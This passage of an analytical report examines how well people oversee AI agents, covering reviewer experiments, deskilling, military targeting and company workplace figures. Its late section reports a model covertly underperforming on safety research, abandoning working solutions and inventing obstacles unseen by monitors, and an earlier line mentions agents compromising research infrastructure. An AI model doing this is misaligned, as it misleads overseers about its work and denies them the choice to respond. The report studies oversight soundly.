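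Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the engineer with 400 changes caught the same share of defects in the 40 they had time to review, they would catch about 4 percent of all defects. If there were 50 changes in total, they would catch about 32 percent.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect, so five more minutes might not have helped those who missed it. Still, these times suggest that a reviewer who has 72 seconds would struggle to catch such a defect.

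The experiment probably makes reviewers look worse than they are in ordinary work. The researchers designed the defects to be hard to see, and the participants lacked long experience with the program. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. On the other hand, the participants reviewed one piece of work at a time, knew they were being recorded, and did not have hundreds more changes waiting.

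Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotate between jobs, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors might have to be frequent to keep people careful. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are very small, but the pattern fits the idea that a failure makes people careful only briefly. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants caught 28 percent of silent defects before seeing their results from the first three tasks and 51 percent afterward, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

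Mitchell and colleagues answer the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the user is trying to follow it. In the programming experiment, people who used AI agents more often were no better at catching defects. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners catching 17 percent of defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but if the pattern is right, good oversight depends on people who could do the work themselves.

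### Where the next checkers will come from

In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, people gain experience by doing the work or by practising it, and lose it over time. It settles at

(share of time spent working + share of time spent practising) / rate of loss

Suppose people spend 50 percent of their time on the work and 10 percent practising, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 6 units. If AI takes over enough of the work that they spend only 10 percent of their time on it, their experience falls to 2 units and each check costs three times as much. To get back to 6, they would have to spend 50 percent of their time practising. The paper suggests that AI simulations might make practice more effective, but someone would still have to pay for the time people spend practising.

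Beginners have the most to lose, because AI takes over the routine work that used to train them. The evidence on whether firms are hiring fewer of them is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number of employees had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

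The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two, because a weak market for young workers can look like an effect of AI. Even the American figure is small compared with the growth in work to check. If the gap lasted for decades and every senior expert had started as a junior in the same field, there would eventually be about 19 percent fewer experts. The engineer's company could then do about 32 reviews a day instead of 40, for 400 changes. A shortage of juniors makes the problem worse, but the number of agents causes most of it.

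The number of people starting to train in computing is also falling. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that enrolment in four-year computer science programmes in the US fell by 8.1 percent in the 2025–26 academic year. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*.

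Experts may also help to replace themselves. Each time a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the correction can become training data that reduces the need for the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Lawyers as a group might gain by refusing to do this work, but each one gains by taking the pay, since another lawyer would probably supply the same knowledge. This threatens experts' income more clearly than it threatens oversight. If the AI really learns to avoid an error, people have one less thing to check. But firms may dismiss the experts because the familiar errors have stopped, and then have nobody who can recognise an unfamiliar one.

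People who keep their jobs may lose skill through disuse. Some of the best evidence comes from the fraction trials that Chin and colleagues cited, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). However, the first trial exaggerated the effect because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 problems that came before the final test. People with the AI assistant could reach three by copying its answers, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group than in the group without it.

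In the second trial, everyone took a test before the assistant was introduced, which removed this problem. Among 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems without it, compared with 77 percent in the control group. The loss was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65 percent, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

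*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores with AI overstated their ability. An employer who judges reviewers by their AI-assisted work could overestimate them in the same way and find out only when the AI fails.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and mostly tested people who were not experts. The best-known evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors working without AI, who found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the number of growths found per procedure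 did not fall significantly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes the evidence for deskilling as nascent and recommends a better test, which would compare doctors who had used AI with similar doctors who never had.

Some firms have their own reasons to preserve workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models an employer that can involve workers more actively in AI-assisted tasks. Involving less skilled workers this way reduces output today, because the AI is faster or more accurate, but it builds skill the firm may need when the AI fails. Workers also value jobs that teach them something, so offering such jobs can help firms attract them. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. But as AI improves and fails less often, it becomes harder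 to maintain skills that are rarely needed.

### A thousand targets in a day

In war, unchecked work can do the most damage in the least time. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

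The rate alone is not evidence of poor checking, because many people worked in parallel. If 100 officers had been on duty at all times and had split 1,000 targets evenly, each target could have had more than two hours of one officer's attention. Military planners may also have reviewed some targets before the war. The quality of the checking depends on how many people reviewed each target, for how long, and with what information.

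One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

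The alleged causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer with more time but the same file could still have approved the strike. If someone gave a warning and commanders ignored it, the checking worked and the problem was who had the authority to stop the attack. Of the alleged failures, only over-reliance on AI is the kind the programming experiment measured. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know which of these happened, or whether the person who made the final decision had a realistic chance of noticing that the target was a school.

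## What workplaces that use AI agents show so far

The public knows more about how programmers and AI researchers work with agents than about how officers used Maven, because the programmers' and researchers' employers have published figures. The most detailed figures come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they describe. These companies have a commercial reason to report that agents do a lot of the work and, while governments consider new rules, a political reason to report that people are still in charge.

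### Steering code changes at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported that AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved".

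About 12 percent of changes needed neither steering nor contributions from an engineer. In the other 88 percent, steering might mean choosing what a change is for or telling an agent to try again, and contributing might mean redesigning the change or correcting one line. The 88 percent figure therefore doesn't distinguish engineers who directed the work from those who tidied it up.

Under the four-part test, people control the work if they understand it, can change or stop it, affect the outcome when they do, and can keep doing all three. DeepMind's figure is fairly good evidence that people can change or stop the work, since they regularly change the code. It is weaker evidence that they understand what they are changing.

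Across Google, developers review the code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25 percent of the company's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent more recently. Even if the total amount of new code has not grown since October 2024, developers would have three times as much AI-written code to review and a third as much of their own to learn from.

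### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made which decisions in about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 users of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read files, write code and run commands. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled them as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change). On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

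A typical session had about four exchanges. After each instruction, Claude took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words. Four instructions would therefore produce nearly 10,000 words, which would take almost 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

This division of labour is like that of the data scientist who controls a report from its two ends, and it has the same weakness. Even if a user makes 70 percent of the planning decisions, the other 30 percent may matter more. If Claude made a choice like the one between dollars and shares in Gao and Xiao's experiment, the user could make every other decision and still determine little of the answer.

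Leaving more to the agent does not always mean having less control, though. The classifier also rated how well users understood the task. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with twelve for an expert. Experts also got what they wanted more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

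These results fit the first and third parts of the test, since people who understood the task were better at getting an outcome that followed their instructions. However, the AI rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of expertise, even though it compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value.

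An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), looked at how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it act without approval for each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching for trouble instead. This is a better use of attention than approving each step by reflex, provided that they are watching.

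### Lawyers, accountants and managers

In the Claude Code data, the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. The share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled in seven months, to about 20 percent. People in software jobs had a verified success in about 30 percent of their sessions, compared with about 26 percent for everyone else.

Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. The accountant tells Claude exactly which rules a script must apply to reconcile the accounts, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. The accountant cannot read the code but knows what correct accounts look like. To control this kind of work, a person needs to understand accounting, and they can do so without doing any of the execution.

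The example works because the mistake appears in something the accountant knows how to read. If a lawyer has Claude write a script that flags contracts with missing clauses, and the script overlooks one type of clause, the lawyer will see a plausible list and would have to read some of the unflagged contracts to find the error. The session could still count as a success, because Anthropic accepts a user's explicit approval as evidence and does not observe what happens afterwards. Counting approval as evidence may also explain why managers had the highest verified success rate of any group, slightly above software engineers. They may be better at directing an agent, or just more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

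The study also leaves out sessions in which Claude Code runs without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The 70 percent figure is therefore an average only for sessions with people, and including the rest would almost certainly lower it.

The data also come from people who chose to use a coding tool, mostly on tasks they set themselves. An insurance clerk whose employer has installed an agent to settle claims didn't choose the task, may not be able to change the agent's instructions, and may have a quota of claims to approve.

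### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have handed work to AI quickly. The company's December 2025 study *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

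The two figures measure different things, since an engineer can direct and check code that Claude writes. A later Anthropic measure comes closer to measuring delegation, because it counts work as led by Claude if Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, weighted by how long the tasks would take a person. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these percentages.

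Staff have also been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often for at least a year, even on the most open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on those problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If an engineer missed a subtle mistake, the judge might have missed it too.

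Some of the successes are easy to verify. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little guidance. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. The engineer could verify the fix by checking whether the crashes stopped, without following every step. In another case that The Rundown AI describes, Claude repaired and tested a broken data pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. That engineer could refuse but, to decide well, would have needed to know what else the repair might affect.

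Claude also reviews proposed changes. Anthropic checked its past code and found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. This help matters because human review now limits the company's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

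Staff seem less sure of the first and fourth parts of the test. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These two employees may not be typical, but the second learned how little they understood only when the system failed. Counting interventions on the preceding good days would not have revealed this.

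### More agents than researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. At that rate, a researcher who spent all eight hours supervising would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

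The growth is specific to agents that carry out long tasks. Researchers from OpenAI and three American universities compared the company's use of Codex, its agent for coding and other work, with its use of the chatbot ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 99.8 percent of the output tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce (Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026)). According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), an agent can work for minutes or hours between instructions, while exchanges with a chatbot are often short.

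People still step in often on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But agents' unassisted success rate rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Better agents may not explain all of this, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of debugging tasks and 10 percent of design tasks. If a quarter of the delegated tasks are debugging and the rest are design, the overall success rate is 22.5 percent. If three quarters are debugging, it is 47.5 percent, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a similar gap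 for OpenAI's agents, which succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

If researchers have learned which tasks the agents can do and delegate accordingly, the higher success rate partly reflects human control. An intervention count would not include this control, because researchers exercise it before the work starts by keeping back tasks the agents can't do.

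OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a classification of AI research developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the output, and the company says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. But that fraction is measured in tokens, and an important plan can be very short. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code and then one sentence recommending that the team drop a project. Planning would make up well under 0.1% of its output, even if the team always followed its recommendations.

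At least one OpenAI team has let agents write all the code for a product. *Harness engineering* (February 2026), by the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo, describes the product, which began with three engineers and grew to about a million lines. Over five months, the team merged about 1,500 changes. People could review them but did not have to, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. The engineers concentrated on writing down rules, building tests and improving the information available to the agents. They could therefore control the product through its rules and visible behaviour, but none of them had to understand a piece of code before it was merged.

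OpenAI has shown that it can stop its agents, which is the second part of the test. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. But researchers used much of the hardware for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. People could decide which model ran, but the total amount of AI work hardly changed. A government that wanted to slow AI research as a whole would have to restrict more than one model.

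### Two large rewrites

Software companies used to avoid rewriting large programs because the work took years and customers saw little benefit. In 2026 agents made it much quicker. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so this account comes from a company describing its own product.

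GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

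The main human decisions in a project like this are whether to rewrite the program, which language to use, what the new version must do, and when it is good enough to replace the old one. These decisions set the project's direction and are few enough for one person to make.

One person could not have read all the code in the time available. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, and the new version of Bun is about as long as the old one, reading without sleep for all 11 days would cover only a fifth of the new code. At that rate, GitHub's 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, about a working year.

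Tests can do much of the checking instead, because in a rewrite the old program already shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run the same tests on both versions and look for differences, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before a program runs. The test results then in effect determine whether each part of the new version is acceptable. People control that decision if they chose the tests well, but behaviour that no test covers can change without anyone noticing.

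Rewrites do well on the second and third parts of the test. A firm can keep the old version until it trusts the new one, and an engineer who changes a requirement can test whether the program has changed to match. The fourth part is harder to meet, because the firm now owns hundreds of thousands of lines of code that perhaps nobody has read in full. If a fault appears that the agents can't repair, somebody has to learn the code before fixing it.

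Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost to reading all of the software. At $100 an hour, 2,000 hours of reading would cost $200,000, more than GitHub's reported AI bill. But if the old method took five engineers a year at $200,000 each, it cost $1 million, and the AI bill and a full reading together would cost two thirds less. A firm in this position can afford to keep people who understand its software. Ten readers could finish in five weeks, but the firm would have to release later, and a competitor might release first.

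New work can't be checked against an old version. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI acted quickly once somebody had found the error, and withdrawing a manuscript does little damage. A sign error in a program that moves money could have lost a great deal of it in one day.

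### Does choosing what to do stay human?

In all these cases, people chose the goal. The optimistic reading is that they will keep doing so because choosing well requires judgement that AI lacks. Researchers call this judgement "taste", a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of it in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. They compared the AI with the best attempt at each task from 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used the experiments' computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

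The best attempt is a demanding standard for the AI, since the typical expert did worse. AI models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would make it about ten times higher by October. This suggests that the best models were only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December and overtook them around the middle of 2026. Eight tasks are too few to show how far this extends to other kinds of research, and AI research may suit AI models unusually well because a computer can run the experiments.

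The result changes the cost of leaving these choices to people. Suppose the best expert needs $230,000 of computing power to answer a question and the AI needs $100,000. Keeping the expert in charge costs an extra $130,000. If the AI's efficiency doubled again, the extra cost would rise to $180,000, though it could never exceed $230,000. A company might pay this if it valued human judgement for other reasons, but the expert would no longer be making the better choices.

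Anthropic found a similar trend by a different method. It picked 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model's was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the results don't show that Claude is better overall. The improvement over five months is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments.

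In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

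OpenAI's researchers gave a more mixed account. In interviews, they complained about their agents' research judgement, and when asked about specific ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

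Google DeepMind has gone further by letting agents control some of its computing power and decide which experiments to run with it, according to comments in November by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of its Gemini models (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The laboratory has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control. People keep formal authority because they set the amount and can take it back. But the agents have real authority over which experiments to run with it, unless somebody reads their reasoning and is prepared to overrule them.

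Two days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress. In October Google had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Both statements could be true. If each advance has become harder to make, for example, AI could contribute a lot while progress continues at its usual speed. Either way, the October figure of 88 percent may no longer describe who chooses.

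These examples suggest that people still choose the aims of research but no longer reliably choose the experiments. In TasteVal and both Anthropic studies, a person had already decided what question to answer. Someone who sets the question can still have a great deal of control, as long as the answer responds to what they wanted. But the boundary between choosing aims and choosing experiments moves as agents improve. A laboratory director might at first ask whether a certain training method works, later ask for a better method, and eventually ask only for a better model. The director sets the aim every time, but the agents decide more and more of what it means in practice.

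### Work that changes with its purpose

An agent may also do worse work than it could, depending on what the work is for. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it was assigned AI safety research.

To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

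The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the safety tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, could look harmful, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. If the model had refused, the researchers would have known that it objected and could have explained the purpose, changed the task or given it to someone else. Instead, the model appeared to try and fail, which kept them from making that choice.

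This fails the third part of the test, because the researchers set the task but the outcome did not follow from their decision as they expected. It could also mislead them about the research. If a laboratory gave agents 1,000 such items and they completed 100, the researchers might conclude that the problem was very hard and stop working on it, with no way of knowing that the same agents could have completed 160.

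OpenAI found the gap by comparing matched tasks, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but the company did not find the exact cause. The experiment is good evidence that a person can choose the aim, give clear instructions and still not get the agent's best work. But it tested one model on a kind of work that a model might have unusual doubts about, so it only weakly suggests that agents hold back on ordinary office tasks.

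### What an intervention count leaves out

Most of the workplace figures count how often people took part. They include the 88 percent of code changes at DeepMind, the interruptions in Claude Code and the falling corrections at Anthropic. Very different situations can produce the same count. In the invented example below, an engineer supervises 100 agent tasks a month.

| | Tasks with a serious fault | Interventions | Faults the engineer corrects | Faults that remain |
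|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The agent improves | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The engineer pays less attention | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| The engineer changes only matters of style | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Interventions fall by half in each of the last three rows, but the number of remaining faults halves in one and doubles in another. If a company published only its intervention count, readers could not tell how the number of remaining faults had changed, and the company might not know either.

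More interventions would not necessarily be better either. Some make the work worse, like the detours that Anthropic collected. Others change nothing, because the agent would have corrected the mistake at the next step anyway.

To find out whether interventions matter, a firm could copy some tasks when a person steps in. One copy would continue with the intervention and the other without it, and someone who didn't know which was which would compare the results. This is easy with software, since copying a program harms nobody, but it would be impossible with a medical treatment or a dismissal. The firm could also check a random sample of tasks in which nobody intervened, to find faults that people missed. Supervisors could be asked to write down why they were stepping in before they saw what happened next, which would help separate informed decisions from lucky ones.

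Companies that sell agents have little reason to publish results that make their customers' supervision look useless, so the tests would be more convincing if outsiders ran them. METR, an outside organisation, has already examined AI research at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in November that performance on clearly defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR measured the pace of the work rather than who controlled it, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.
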